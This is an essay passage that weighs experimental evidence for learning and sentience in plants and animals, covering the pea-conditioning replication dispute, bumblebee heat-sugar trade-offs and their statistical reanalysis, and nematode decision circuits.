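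In *On plants and principles*, Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo respond to a 2020 summary of the framework that Birch wrote with Ginsburg and Jablonka. They find a critical oversight in the framework's basis in heredity. Biologists can make claims about unlimited heredity because the known chemistry of DNA constrains what it can encode. Nobody has a comparable account of the physical basis of learning in all living things, so it is less clear that only one type of system could support unlimited learning. A plant could in principle reach the same abilities through different machinery. That is a fair reason to keep an open mind about plants, but it is not evidence that they have these abilities.

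It is also unclear whether the bundled abilities always occur together. If some species can do trace conditioning but not second-order conditioning, and others the reverse, there is no single capacity to mark a transition. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this as something to test, and they also predict that people will lose these abilities for stimuli they don't consciously perceive. The proposal is stronger for making predictions that could fail, but it depends on disputed human evidence about awareness and conditioning.

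Jablonka and Ginsburg's proposed criteria for pain rest on a similar standard. Experiments on plants have addressed a much more modest question, whether a plant can learn at all.

### Habituation in the sensitive plant

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaflets within seconds when disturbed, probably as a defence against plant-eating animals. Wilhelm Pfeffer showed in 1873 that the response weakens with repeated stimulation. In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) tested whether this weakening is learning and whether it depends on how much the plant loses by folding. Folding reduces photosynthesis by up to 40%, which matters more in dim light.

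The experimenters put each potted plant in a holder that slid down a steel rail and dropped it 15 centimetres onto foam, hard enough to close all its leaves. Fifty-six plants, half in dim light and half in bright light, got seven series of 60 drops in one day. Other plants got a single drop, as a baseline. After each series the experimenters measured how far three randomly chosen leaves on each plant had reopened. Leaves began to reopen after four to six drops, and by the end of training they had stopped closing altogether. The plants' response changed faster and more completely in dim light, as would be expected given that closed leaves capture less light.

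The effect also lasted. Six days later, the dim-light plants responded just as they had at the end of training, while the effect in the bright-light plants had declined by 23%. The experimenters left a smaller group undisturbed for 28 days and switched them to the opposite light, and these plants still kept their leaves open when dropped. Gagliano and colleagues accepted that the six-day result might have been rapid relearning rather than memory, because they took the measurements only after 60 drops. But they also noticed that during the 60 drops some plants failed to close fully and others reopened after two or three drops.

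The psychologist Robert Biegler argued that this was insufficient evidence of habituation because the plants might have been exhausted. Folding and reopening leaves uses energy, and a plant that has run out of it will also stop responding. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, replied that the original experiment had ruled this out. After the sixth series of drops, the experimenters had shaken each plant for five seconds, and all the leaves had closed, so the plants could still fold. When the experimenters dropped the plants again ten minutes later, the leaves stayed open, so the plants still responded differently to shaking and dropping.

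The trained plants' response to the shake rules out complete exhaustion, but a partly depleted plant might ignore a weak stimulus and respond to a strong one. The experimenters chose the shake because it closed the leaves of untrained plants as effectively as a drop did. But both stimuli close the leaves completely, and stimuli that produce the same maximum response can still differ in strength. Training some plants with shaking and testing them with drops would settle the matter. If each group ignored only the stimulus it was trained on, strength could not be the explanation. Gagliano and colleagues called the shake a test of dishabituation, which in the animal literature usually means that the *original* stimulus regains its effect after a new one. Here the drops did not regain their effect. The experiment instead showed that the plants' habituation was specific to one stimulus, which is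 a different but equally relevant property.

The habituation result in plants is probably real, since fatigue is a poor explanation for an effect that survives 28 days of rest. But it is only weak evidence for plant sentience, because slime moulds also habituate and this kind of learning can be explained without feeling.

### Peas in a Y-shaped maze

Two years later Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported a more ambitious result: classical conditioning in the garden pea. Pea seedlings grow towards blue light, so the light could stand in for Pavlov's food, and a small fan stood in for the metronome. Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped plastic pipe that forced it into one of two arms.

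Training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session the fan blew for 90 minutes. The light came on after the first hour and stayed on for an hour, so the two overlapped for 30 minutes. The fan and the light were always on the same arm for some seedlings and always on opposite arms for the others. The experimenters moved the light between the arms from session to session, so that only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear next.

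On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, 26 of them got the fan without any light, while 19 control seedlings got neither. The experimenters always placed the fan to predict light in the arm opposite the last light, so a seedling that just grew towards the last light would go the wrong way. All 19 controls grew towards the last light. Of the seedlings that got the fan, 62% in the same-arm group grew towards it, and 69% in the opposite-arm group grew away from it. Gagliano and colleagues called this the first unequivocal evidence of associative learning in a plant.

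The design has several strengths. An attraction to moving air could explain the results of the same-arm group but not those of the opposite-arm group. In a pilot with lights on both arms, the fan had no significant effect on 30 seedlings. The person scoring each seedling did not know its treatment, although the colleague recording the scores did.

The statistical tests (*p* = 0.0027 and *p* = 0.0017) compared the fan groups with controls that grew towards the last light every time, so they show that the fan had an effect, but not that the peas grew where it predicted light. If the fan merely disrupted the response to the last light, the seedlings would grow at random and about half would end up in the "correct" arm. The reported figure was 17 of 26. A coin tossed 26 times comes up heads at least 17 times in about 8% of cases. Adding the 11 correct seedlings out of 18 from the matching group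 in a second experiment lowers this to about 5%. This is suggestive, but much weaker evidence of learning than the published *p*-values seem to provide. The pilot doesn't help, since it tested whether the fan attracts or repels seedlings, not whether it disrupts their response to an earlier light.

The second experiment used 83 seedlings and varied the time on their internal clocks during training. Seedlings that trained in their own daytime did about as well as those in the first experiment. Those that trained partly outside it chose correctly 47% of the time, and those that trained in their night only 20%. Gagliano and colleagues suggested that peas learn only when learning is useful. However, while all of the daytime controls grew towards where the light had last been, only 46% of the partly shifted controls and 70% of the night controls did. Because the response to light was itself unreliable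 in those two groups, their results cannot show much about learning.

### The failed replication

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), the plant biologist Kasey Markel repeated the experiment on a larger scale. An independent observer scored the plants while the experimenter was in another room, and counted a seedling only if it had grown more than five millimetres into exactly one arm. Markel used a different variety of pea because the original was not available. To address the problem of disruption, Markel also added control seedlings that experienced the moving light without any fan during training. Some of these got a fan for the first time on the final day.

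The trained seedlings showed no sign of learning. In the same-arm condition, 61 trained seedlings did not differ significantly from 60 controls (*p* = 0.335), and in the opposite-arm condition, 42 did not differ significantly from 40 controls (*p* = 0.387). More surprisingly, the controls leaned only slightly towards the last light, and one of the new control groups was statistically indistinguishable from random. About 40% of all the plants were excluded because they had grown too fast or too slowly.

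Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's study had not tested learning. They compared it to expecting dogs to salivate at a metronome when they didn't salivate at food. They suspected stray light. Their own mazes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room, whereas Markel's mazes were packed into a growth cabinet, where light could leak from one to another or reflect off the walls.

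Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, conceded that an unreliable response to light made learning harder to detect, and that the closer spacing had raised the background light. But the light inside each maze came overwhelmingly from its own lamp, and all the lamps were on at once. After adjusting photographs of both set-ups to a common standard, Markel found that most of the apparent difference in brightness came from the cameras. Markel also questioned the original result. *Arabidopsis* seedlings have barely started to bend after an hour of blue light, and experimenters normally shine that light from the side, whereas in the maze it came mostly from above. It would be surprising if a single hour of such light, after earlier sessions on the opposite side, always decided where a pea grew many hours later.

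Gagliano and colleagues are right that a conditioning experiment fails as a test if the unconditioned stimulus doesn't work, so Markel's data do not show that peas cannot learn. Markel's extra controls have a similar limitation, because the fan has little to disrupt in seedlings that barely follow the last light. But the reply also makes the original finding depend on the perfect response to light in the original controls, which Markel could not reproduce. To defend the learning result, researchers would first have to show that this response is real.

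Cvrčková and Konrádová offer one possible explanation in *Associative learning in plants*. Before the experiment, Gagliano's team raised its seedlings under white fluorescent tubes, while Markel used a mixture of red and blue LEDs, which lacks green and other wavelengths that plants detect. Early light affects how a plant grows and responds later, so the seedlings may have entered the maze in different condition. The peas also differed in variety and perhaps in age. Cvrčková and Konrádová leave open whether plants can learn by association, but doubt that the ability is biologically relevant if it disappears whenever the lamps change.

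Calvo's laboratory, the MINT Lab, has also tried to repeat the experiment. Its paper *A case study of learning in plants* identifies 11 problems that anyone attempting it must solve, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. The University of Murcia describes a further attempt with seeds and methods from the original team, a larger sample, time-lapse photography and an analysis plan fixed in advance. According to its project page, the opaque mazes used so far make it impossible to accept or reject associative learning, because nobody can watch the plants inside them. The project ran from 2018 to 2022, but the page gives no result. FORRT's entry on *Learning by Association in Plants*, part of an online atlas of replication studies, still lists only Markel's failed replication.

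### Strawberries, tomatoes and mimosas

Proponents can also cite Latzel and Münzbergová's experiment on wild strawberries, which spread by sending out runners that root and form new plants. During training, nutrient-rich soil was always in the light for some plants and always in the shade for others. The experiment then tested whether the plants would favour light or shade when the nutrients were gone. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report that the strawberries could associate nutrients with light levels and use this to anticipate where nutrients would be.

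Mallatt and colleagues read the same data very differently. Plants that had trained in the light put significantly more biomass into lighted patches, as predicted, but did not put more new plants there. For plants that had trained in the shade, the pattern for number and biomass was reversed, and neither result quite reached significance. Latzel and Münzbergová also sprayed some plants with a chemical that removes certain marks from DNA, to try to erase what the plants had learned. The only significant effect was the opposite of the one they predicted. With several measures and several groups, one result in the expected direction is weak evidence, and Mallatt and colleagues seem right to complain that the study treats the whole pattern as positive without discussing the failures.

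Most of the earlier studies of plant learning date from the 1960s and used mimosas. A 2018 review by Adelman found both positive and negative results, and none of the positive ones had been replicated. In their 2023 commentary on the plant sentience article, Baciadonna, Macri and Giurfa, who study learning and emotion in honeybees, concluded that experiments across the field either lacked essential controls or could not be reproduced. They argued that learning therefore cannot yet support the hypothesis that plants are sentient, but they did not see this as a reason to stop investigating.

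Researchers have continued to look for associative learning in plants, measuring gene activity instead of growth. Bhandawat and colleagues exposed *Arabidopsis* to music and then to heat, with some overlap, and reported that the plants' heat-response genes later reacted to the music. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) describes a similar experiment with ultrasound and drought. Five days after a single training session, either stimulus alone could produce the same pattern of gene activity. A 2024 review, *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, describes growing evidence that plants form associations and cites the pea study as a demonstration.

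That overstates the evidence for learning in peas. The gene studies are interesting, but plants are known to respond faster or more strongly after an earlier stress, which botanists call priming. A tomato plant that has been through a drought may react more strongly to many things. Only a comparison with plants that received ultrasound and drought at unrelated times could show that the pairing itself made the difference. Independent laboratories would then need to repeat the result, which hasn't happened for any claim of associative learning in plants. Katja Tielbörger's group at Tübingen has gone back to the mimosa because its leaves show at once whether it has responded. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Like Pavlov's Famous Dog?* describes the project's aim of finding out whether plants can learn as Pavlov's dog did.

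### Would conditioning in plants matter?

Mallatt and colleagues argue that even if plants can be classically conditioned, this would not show that they are conscious. They say that scientists have always considered this kind of learning nonconscious, and that conditioning in the spinal cord proves it can happen without consciousness. Markel, who would welcome a successful replication, agrees that learning does not imply experience.

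Spinal cord experiments show that conditioning is not sufficient for feeling, which counts against only the strong version of the argument from flexible behaviour. Conditioning would be irrelevant to the weak version too only if plants without feeling were just as likely to learn as plants with feeling, and the cord experiments don't show that.

The claim is also too broad as applied to classical conditioning in animals. Trace conditioning and second-order conditioning are forms of classical learning, and both are on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list. Ruling out all classical learning as evidence means rejecting that list, and the spinal cord experiments give no reason to do so, because the cord shows neither ability. It would be more accurate to say that *simple* classical conditioning is weak evidence.

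In the pea experiment, the fan and the light overlapped, so the seedlings did not have to link events separated in time, and they already had the response. A positive result would therefore show learning like the sea hare's, well short of the honeybee's. Cvrčková and Konrádová cite theoretical work showing that networks of genes that switch between two stable states can form and store associations, and such networks exist in every kind of cell. If ordinary cell machinery can do this, we should expect some unfeeling organisms to learn this way, so finding another organism that does tells us little about feeling. Mallatt and colleagues are therefore nearly right about peas, though this argument supports them better than the comparison with the spinal cord does, because plants have no synapses to adjust.

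The finding would still have some value as evidence against the belief that plant behaviour is hardwired. Gagliano and colleagues also wanted to see whether peas would extend what they had learned to a new cue in place of the fan. A more telling test for sentience would use the items on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list. An experimenter could train seedlings to grow towards a fan that predicts light, pair the light with something harmful while the fan is absent, and then see whether the seedlings still grow towards the fan. A plant that had merely acquired a new trigger for an old response would keep growing towards it, whereas one that turned away would be using the fan to anticipate an outcome whose value had changed, which a severed spinal cord has never done. Nobody can run this experiment until someone has peas that reliably learn to associate the fan with light.

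## Weighing reward against harm: motivational trade-offs

In the spinal cord experiments, a rat's leg could escape the shock by staying up, without losing any reward. Outside the laboratory, animals often must accept some harm to get food, water or shelter. Researchers who study motivational trade-offs recreate that conflict and measure how much harm an animal will accept for how large a reward. If its choices change with the size of the harm or the reward, the animal appears to be weighing them, and many researchers take this as a sign that the harm feels bad and the reward feels good.

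Many trade-offs in biology don't involve motivation. Chickadees (small North American songbirds) seem to have evolved better spatial memory in harsher climates at the expense of mental flexibility, but individual birds didn't weigh one against the other. Brown and Birch count a trade-off as motivational only if balancing the competing options helps produce the behaviour at the time. Experimenters who observe only the behaviour have to infer that this balancing took place.

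### Cabanac's rats and the common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac wanted to know how animals choose between unrelated needs. In an early experiment, he and a colleague made rats cross a cold tunnel to reach their food, and the rats switched to larger, less frequent meals. Later, Balasko and Cabanac gave thirsty rats a sweetened drink that they could reach only through a tunnel, and varied the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness. Each small rise in warmth or sweetness led the rats to drink a little more. The experimenters could use these results to predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination of temperature and sweetness.

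The smoothness of this pattern matters because it shows that Cabanac's rats kept responding to both motivations. In much older experiments on how electric shocks affect eating, one motivation overrode the other beyond a certain point.

Cabanac explained this by proposing that pleasure is a common currency. Cold and sweetness are hard to compare directly, but an animal can compare them by how pleasant or unpleasant they feel, as a shopper can compare a coat and a train ticket by price. On his account, the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and a rat kept drinking as long as the experience as a whole felt good. He also pointed to experiments in which electrical stimulation of certain brain areas rewards an animal but, unlike food, never satisfies it. This suggests that the brain has a signal for reward in general as well as signals for particular needs. Researchers found similar trade-offs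 in iguanas, goldfish and trout.

The idea is still influential. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, a proposal for comparing the experiences of different species, treats valence as an evaluative common currency and holds that it must be present wherever animals make decisions based on affect. The second claim is true almost by definition, and it does not establish which decisions are based on affect.

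The rats' behaviour shows that something in them combines cold and sweetness into a single quantity that controls drinking, but not that they feel this quantity. An electronic controller that added one voltage for temperature and another for sweetness would produce an equally smooth pattern. Cabanac's argument therefore needs a further reason to think that rats use feelings to combine the two. There are good reasons of other kinds, such as rats having brains much like ours, but the argument is harder to make for animals without such brains.

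### Hermit crabs and their shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and often have to decide whether to move. The biologist Robert Elwood used this to test whether crabs respond to harm only by reflex. He and Appel put crabs into shells adapted to deliver small electric shocks to the abdomen. Some crabs had shells from a snail species they liked, and others had shells from one they liked much less. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes how the voltage started low and rose slowly.

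The crabs first reacted by withdrawing into the shell or "shrugging", and the kind of shell did not affect the voltage at which this happened. However, crabs in the less preferred shells got out at a lower voltage.

Crabs left poor shells at a lower voltage than good ones, but they did not start reacting at a lower voltage, as they should have if poor shells conducted the shock better or fit in a way that made it sting more. The shocks seem to have been equally noticeable in both shells, and only the decision to leave depended on what the crab would be giving up. In a later experiment, crabs that could smell a predator also put up with a higher voltage before leaving.

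Elwood reasoned that a reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs, but the nervous system can strengthen or weaken reflexes according to circumstances, and even a sea anemone's reflexes can give way to a second stimulus. The crab might also follow something like the parasitoid wasp's rule for leaving a patch. A good shell would raise its tendency to stay, a shock would lower it, and the crab would leave when that tendency fell below some threshold.

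A crab's response to shock is unlikely to be a simple contest between two reflexes, mainly because so many factors affect how it judges a shell. Crabs take account of a shell's size, weight, fit and colour, which they can judge by touch, sight or memory. They also respond to how tired they are, how well a rival is likely to fight, and whether the local predators crush shells or peel them open. Shocked crabs also tended the affected area and inspected the shell, and for 24 hours afterwards they were readier to investigate and choose new ones. Brown and Birch think that a shocked crab seems to weigh the shock against a fairly abstract representation of how good its shell is. These results leave open whether that representation comes with any feeling.

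### Bumblebees at hot feeders

Bees had already shown signs of balancing food against danger. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* mentions that Asian honeybees take both food quality and the risk of predators into account, and that a honeybee attacked at a food source will stop other bees from dancing to advertise it. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) used a controlled experiment to test whether sugar would make bumblebees less averse to damaging heat.

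Each of 41 bees entered an arena alone and found four feeders, two marked with pink squares and two with yellow. The two feeders of one colour always held a 40% sucrose solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which of four groups the bee belonged to. All the feeders were at room temperature in the first stage. In the second stage the experimenters heated the two feeders that always held 40% to 55°C, a temperature bees avoid. Each bee could then choose between the 40% solution at a heated feeder and the alternative at an unheated one.

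When all the feeders held equally strong sugar solution, heating some of them cut their share of feeding from 50% to 30%. The bees avoided the heat less when the cool feeders held weaker solution. Many sat on a hot feeder to get 40% sucrose when the alternative was 10%.

A bee cannot tell how strong an unscented sugar solution is without tasting it, so it has to use what it has learned about each colour to decide where to land. Bees landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first foraging trip and 1.09 times on their last, which suggests that they had stopped checking and were relying on colour or position. This sets the bees apart from an organism that merely responds to two stimuli acting on it at once.

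The same group also ran a memory test, in which the feeders held only water and none was hot. The bees still preferred the colour that had been hot if it had also been much sweeter, and still avoided it if both colours had offered equal sugar. This rules out that they were sensing warmth as they approached. The published comparison found no difference between the bees' choices in the test and while the heat was on (*P* = 1 in both groups), but only ten bees took part, so it was very unlikely to detect one. If there were five bees in each group, this type of statistical test could not give a *P* value much below 0.06, even if every bee changed its behaviour in the same direction. The memory test supports the claim that bees remember, but it cannot show that the remembered preferences match the original ones.

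### What the interaction term tests

Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University challenged the result in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees* (2026). They used signal detection theory, which models a choice as a comparison between noisy signals. In a simple model, a bee gives sugar a positive value and heat a negative one, adds them with some random error, and goes where the total is higher. Such a bee will tolerate heat for better sugar, even though the value it puts on heat never changes. Read and Nityananda argued that a trade-off bears on sentience only if it depends on internal representations and shows a statistical interaction between the two stimuli. They agreed that the bees' use of colour satisfies the first condition, but disputed that there was an interaction.

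An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. Statistical models for this kind of data usually work with odds instead of percentages. For the share *p* of feeding at the 40% feeders, such a model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bS* + *cH* + *dSH*

where *S* is the strength of the sugar at the alternative feeders and *H* is 1 when the 40% feeders are hot and 0 when they are not. If *d* is zero, heat multiplies the odds by the same factor in every group.

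When measured in percentage points, the same effect of heat can look larger or smaller depending on the bees' starting preference. When the sugar was equal, heat lowered the bees' preference from 50% to 30%, so it multiplied the odds by 3/7. Suppose that another group, offered only weak sugar as the alternative, chose the 40% feeders 95% of the time before any heating. Multiplying those odds by 3/7 lowers the preference to about 89%. The first group's preference falls by 20 percentage points and the second group's by only 6. On a graph of percentages, the second group would seem to be ignoring the heat to get better sugar, although heat multiplied the odds by the same factor in both groups.

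Gibbons and colleagues agree that a trade-off with fixed values would not be enough. They reported a negative *d*, meaning that heat put bees off more when the alternative was good than when it was poor, even after allowing for the fixed factor. Both sides think this result would be relevant to sentience.

Even a real interaction might have a simple explanation, however. Suppose that bees visit the weaker feeders on one trip in twenty to check on them. Their preference for the stronger sugar could then never rise much above 95%, and where the difference in sugar was large, adding heat would barely lower it. The analysis would show an interaction even though the bees weighed heat in the same way throughout. MaBouDi and colleagues (2020) point out that bees can develop a preference for one colour without comparing the options, by matching how often they choose each one to how often it has produced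 a reward.

Experience could also have caused the effect. The heated stage always came after the unheated one, and none of the four groups had both stages without heat. If the bees were still learning which colour was sweeter, their preference would have grown stronger in the second stage wherever the sugars differed. That would also look like lower sensitivity to heat when the alternative was poor. A fifth group with no heat in either stage would show how much of the effect comes from experience.

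### The dispute over the statistics

Read and Nityananda reanalysed the original data and found no support for the published conclusion. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, replied that the criticism concerned a model they had not used. They did find that the main text of their 2022 article had mistakenly reported the interaction from an earlier version of the model (*P* = 0.039) instead of the final one (*P* = 0.033). The correction does not change the interpretation of the result.

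Part of the disagreement was about which bees to include. The 2022 analysis left out nine bees because they had not shown the expected preference for sugar in the unheated stage. Read and Nityananda said this removed nearly a third of the bees, whereas Gibbons and colleagues said it was 22%. The two figures may have different denominators. Nine is 22% of all 41 bees, but 29% of the 31 left after setting aside the ten bees with equal sugar, none of which failed the criterion. Gibbons and colleagues found that the interaction was still significant in their model with all 41 bees (*P* = 0.037).

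The more serious question was whether the model should let bees differ in their reaction to heat. Read and Nityananda favoured a simpler model, in which bees can differ in their general preferences but heat affects them all equally. They simplified it because the fuller model had produced a warning that it could not estimate all its parts separately. Fitted to all 41 bees, the simpler model showed no significant interaction. Fitted to the selected bees, it showed an interaction in the opposite direction, which disappeared when they removed one bee, number 40.

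Gibbons and colleagues have the better argument here. The bees in their data vary far more in their response to heat than in their baseline preference, and the model that allows for this fits much better, scoring 230 against 314 for the simpler model on a standard measure where lower is better. There is also a biological reason to expect this variation. *Genotypic trade-off between appetitive and aversive capacities in honeybees* found that honeybees differ in how strongly they respond to sugar and to heat, partly for genetic reasons, and that those that learn well with one tend to learn badly with the other. If a model leaves out such differences, the behaviour of a few bees can look like a general effect.

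The reply has the better model, but its evidence is still not strong. It gives *P* = 0.033 for the main analysis, 0.037 with every bee included and 0.041 without bee number 40, all just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Under a common rule for converting *P* values into likelihood ratios, a value of 0.033 favours an effect over no effect by at most about three to one. The direction of the interaction also changed when Read and Nityananda changed the model. This may well be because their model was wrong, but a large effect would probably have kept its direction anyway.

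Read and Nityananda maintained their criticism in a second article, *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs*, which appeared in *Animal Behaviour* early in 2026 and used no new data. Further analysis of the same 41 bees is unlikely to settle the matter, and a larger experiment that varied the order of heating would help much more. It is fairly safe to say that bumblebees will accept damaging heat for better sugar and use learned cues to decide, but it is much less clear that the reward changes how much the heat matters to them.

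### A worm with 302 neurons

Even if Gibbons and colleagues describe the bees' trade-off correctly, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* raises a difficulty, because it also trades off reward against harm and researchers know a good deal about how.

In the experiments, a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose, both harmful to the worm, separates it from a source of diacetyl, an odour that usually signals food. Worms are more likely to cross when the odour is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or they have gone a few hours without food. Earlier exposure to harmful stimuli or infectious bacteria also affects whether they cross. Described in these terms, the worm's behaviour is much like that of Cabanac's rats.

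Its nervous system has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all of them. As Brown and Birch describe it, the decision works roughly like this:

1. One pair of neurons, called AWA, detects the odour, and another pair, ASH, detects the fructose.
2. Signals from AWA favour moving forward, while signals from ASH favour reversing or turning.
3. The two streams meet further on, sometimes in a single neuron, which in effect adds them up, giving some more weight than others. The worm advances or retreats according to the total.
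4. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop between ASH and a neuron called RIM strengthens the warning signal from ASH. Hunger suppresses this loop, so the barrier deters the worm less.
5. Signals from other neurons also adjust how sensitive AWA is to the smell of food.

In some cases three neurons are enough, two to sense and one to combine. The arrangement also has flaws that give away how simple it is. The worm has only two pairs of neurons that draw it towards airborne odours, so odours can interfere with one another and lead the worm to make inconsistent choices. (The researchers who found this are keen to point out that all animals choose inconsistently in some situations.)

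The worm's circuit also complicates the bee dispute. Hunger changes how strongly the barrier counts, rather than just adding to the worm's total, and an interaction term detects this kind of dependence. If the worm's odour neurons damped the warning signal as hunger does, reward and harm would interact too, with hardly any more wiring. An interaction rules out the model in which bees simply add fixed values, but many small circuits could still explain the behaviour.

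Some researchers think findings in worms make motivational trade-offs worthless as evidence of sentience. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, assumed that worms are sentient and looked for the neurons responsible for a trade-off between food and an unpleasant odour. They found a simple hierarchical network, and they and others have concluded that trade-offs can look motivational without any conscious processing. But other researchers are willing to describe worm behaviour in the language of feeling. After an electric shock, worms speed up and ignore food for a while, which one team interpreted as "a form of emotion, akin to fear".

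Brown and Birch say that we cannot be confident enough that the worm lacks sentience to discard a test just because the worm passes it. But they say the circuit does make this particular trade-off poor evidence of sentience, mainly because the trade-off involves no representation of anything beyond the immediate stimulus. Diacetyl attracts the worm directly, and nothing suggests that the worm represents the food that the odour usually comes from. A bee, by contrast, learns that an arbitrary colour goes with sugar or heat, and a crab responds to a combination of features that make up a good shell. The worm may turn out to be more sophisticated, since it seems able to learn its way round a simple maze.

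Plants pose the same problem as worms. A leaf takes in carbon dioxide through pores called stomata, but it also loses water through them. The pores open in the light, when the plant can use carbon dioxide, and close during drought, so the plant gives up some growth to avoid drying out. Each pore has a pair of guard cells, which combine these signals by swelling or shrinking as salts move in and out. The trade-off is continuous and shifts with the plant's condition. As evidence of sentience, though, it is much like the worm's decision, because the guard cells respond to light and to a drought hormone, and nothing in their behaviour requires a representation of the weather or the soil.

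### When pain gets in the way

One objection to Cabanac's idea is that feeling may make trade-offs harder. In a commentary on crab sentience, the philosopher Simon Brown (2022) doubted that even humans have a common currency in their evaluative experience. He argued that pain tends to capture attention and so shuts out the competing needs that a trade-off is supposed to balance.

People who stub a toe on the way to an appointment do not usually experience the pain as something to weigh against being late, and for a moment they may find it hard to think about the appointment at all. Similarly, someone deciding whether to have an operation will probably think more clearly if they know about the problem from a scan than if it is hurting badly at the time.

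In some experiments, people in pain do worse at telling high tones from low ones and at reporting whether a letter on a screen matches the one shown two letters earlier. They also take more risks and give too much weight to stopping their current pain, even compared with pain they could expect later.

If Brown is right, researchers may be reading the behavioural patterns the wrong way round. The smooth balance between cold and sweetness in Cabanac's rats counted as the sign of feeling, while the old shock experiments, in which one motivation overrode the other, looked cruder. But severe pain that captures attention should override other motivations, and a smooth balance might mean that the harm was mild or that the animal did not feel it. Neither pattern can therefore identify pain by itself.

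One reply is that pain may interfere with careful reasoning and still be essential to a more primitive way of choosing. An animal that cannot deliberate might depend on feelings that push it towards food or away from the cold, with the more urgent need pushing harder. Deliberation probably evolved late, so perhaps invertebrates make trade-offs only in this way. That would explain why a crab needs pain where a human sometimes does better without it, but it assumes that only felt states can push an animal to act, and the evidence from the worm suggests that unfelt states can too.

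### Seven ways to make a trade-off

Brown and Birch respond to both problems by asking what might be going on inside an animal when it makes a trade-off. They list seven possible mechanisms, and admit that there could be others. Applied to a bee choosing between a hot feeder with strong sugar and a cool one with weak sugar, they would look like this:

| Mechanism | What would settle the bee's choice | Does it involve feeling? |
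|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The bee considers how the heat and the sugar feel, along with anything else it knows, and decides | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | The bee feels, remembers or imagines both at once, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes |
| Attention capture | Heat and sugar compete before reaching awareness; the bee feels only the winner, which drives its action | Yes |
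| Affectively learned habits | Past pain and pleasure have built a habit; the bee need not feel anything at the moment of choice | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states compete, and one suppresses the other | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has built the habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | An inherited rule turns particular inputs into an action | No |

The worm's decision is consistent with unconscious capture, and the parasitoid wasp follows a fixed rule. The bumblebee experiment is evidence against a fixed rule, because bees are not born knowing that yellow means hot and sweet. But the bees' choices could still be learned habits. During training, they might have learned a single value for each colour that combined its sugar and heat. They would then have weighed reward against harm only while learning, and compared two stored values when choosing.

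An experiment could test whether bees weigh reward against harm when they choose or rely on a single stored value for each feeder. Bees could learn about sugar from a feeder's colour and about heat from a pattern of stripes, with no training feeder having both cues. The experimenters would then offer them new feeders that combined colour and stripes. A bee with only one stored value for each feeder would have no value for the new ones, so a bee that chose sensibly among them would have to combine the two pieces of information as it chose.

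Brown and Birch suggest some tests. If pain captures attention, a harmful stimulus should disrupt whatever else the animal is doing, especially if the task is demanding. Feeling a harm might also count for more than remembering it, in which case a bee should need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to return to one it remembers as hot. They do not present this as a general law, since people sometimes choose more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

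Such tests can show a great deal about how an animal chooses, but some of the mechanisms in the table would be very hard to tell apart by behaviour. Attention capture differs from unconscious capture mainly in whether the winning state is felt, and habits learned from felt rewards differ in the same way from habits learned from unfelt ones. A test might show that a bee relies on learned habits without showing whether it learned them through pleasure. To go further, researchers would need to know how these processes differ in humans, or find that a particular mechanism regularly occurs with other markers of sentience. Brown and Birch report that nobody yet knows how closely the ability to make trade-offs is associated with abilities such as trace conditioning.

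They name the features they think make a trade-off better evidence of sentience. The trade-off should connect good and bad values to a representation of the world, draw on several senses or on information from different times, and interact with attention and memory. They also look for a fast, centralised way of deciding that overrides slower ones and becomes more dominant as the stimulus gets more intense. On their assessment, rats, iguanas, fishes, hermit crabs and bees show some of these features but not all, while nematodes show none. They consider the trade-offs in the first group some evidence of sentience, but far from conclusive.

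This seems about right for the crabs and bees, although some of the features, such as the use of stored representations, mainly exclude simple circuits like the worm's. Only the fast mode of deciding resembles anything specific to pain, and it is the feature that the crab and bee experiments support least.

### Whether a known circuit defeats the inference

The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs (2026) argues in *What does sentience mean at the neural level?* that a trade-off tends to stop counting as a marker of sentience once biologists explain it. His first example is a worm weighing hunger against the risk of drying out. He says biologists call this a trade-off until they know the circuit, and then explain it by a single synapse that inhibits the next neuron.

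Brembs's other example is the fruit fly. As a male courts a female, dopamine gradually rises in his brain and suppresses the neurons that detect threats. Late in courtship he will carry on despite a danger that would have driven him away at the start. Brembs says the fly's valuation of the threat has changed, not that the fly has weighed the danger and decided to stay. He expects neurobiology to discover more cases like this, in which case every criterion that relies on classifying behaviour risks disappearing as knowledge improves.

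The fly need not be a counterexample, since its brain may weigh threat against mating by suppressing the threat signal as mating gets closer. The fly has more to lose by fleeing late in courtship, and its behaviour reflects this. The circuit's mechanism looks like one of the two kinds of capture in Brown and Birch's list, because by the end of courtship the threat barely registers.

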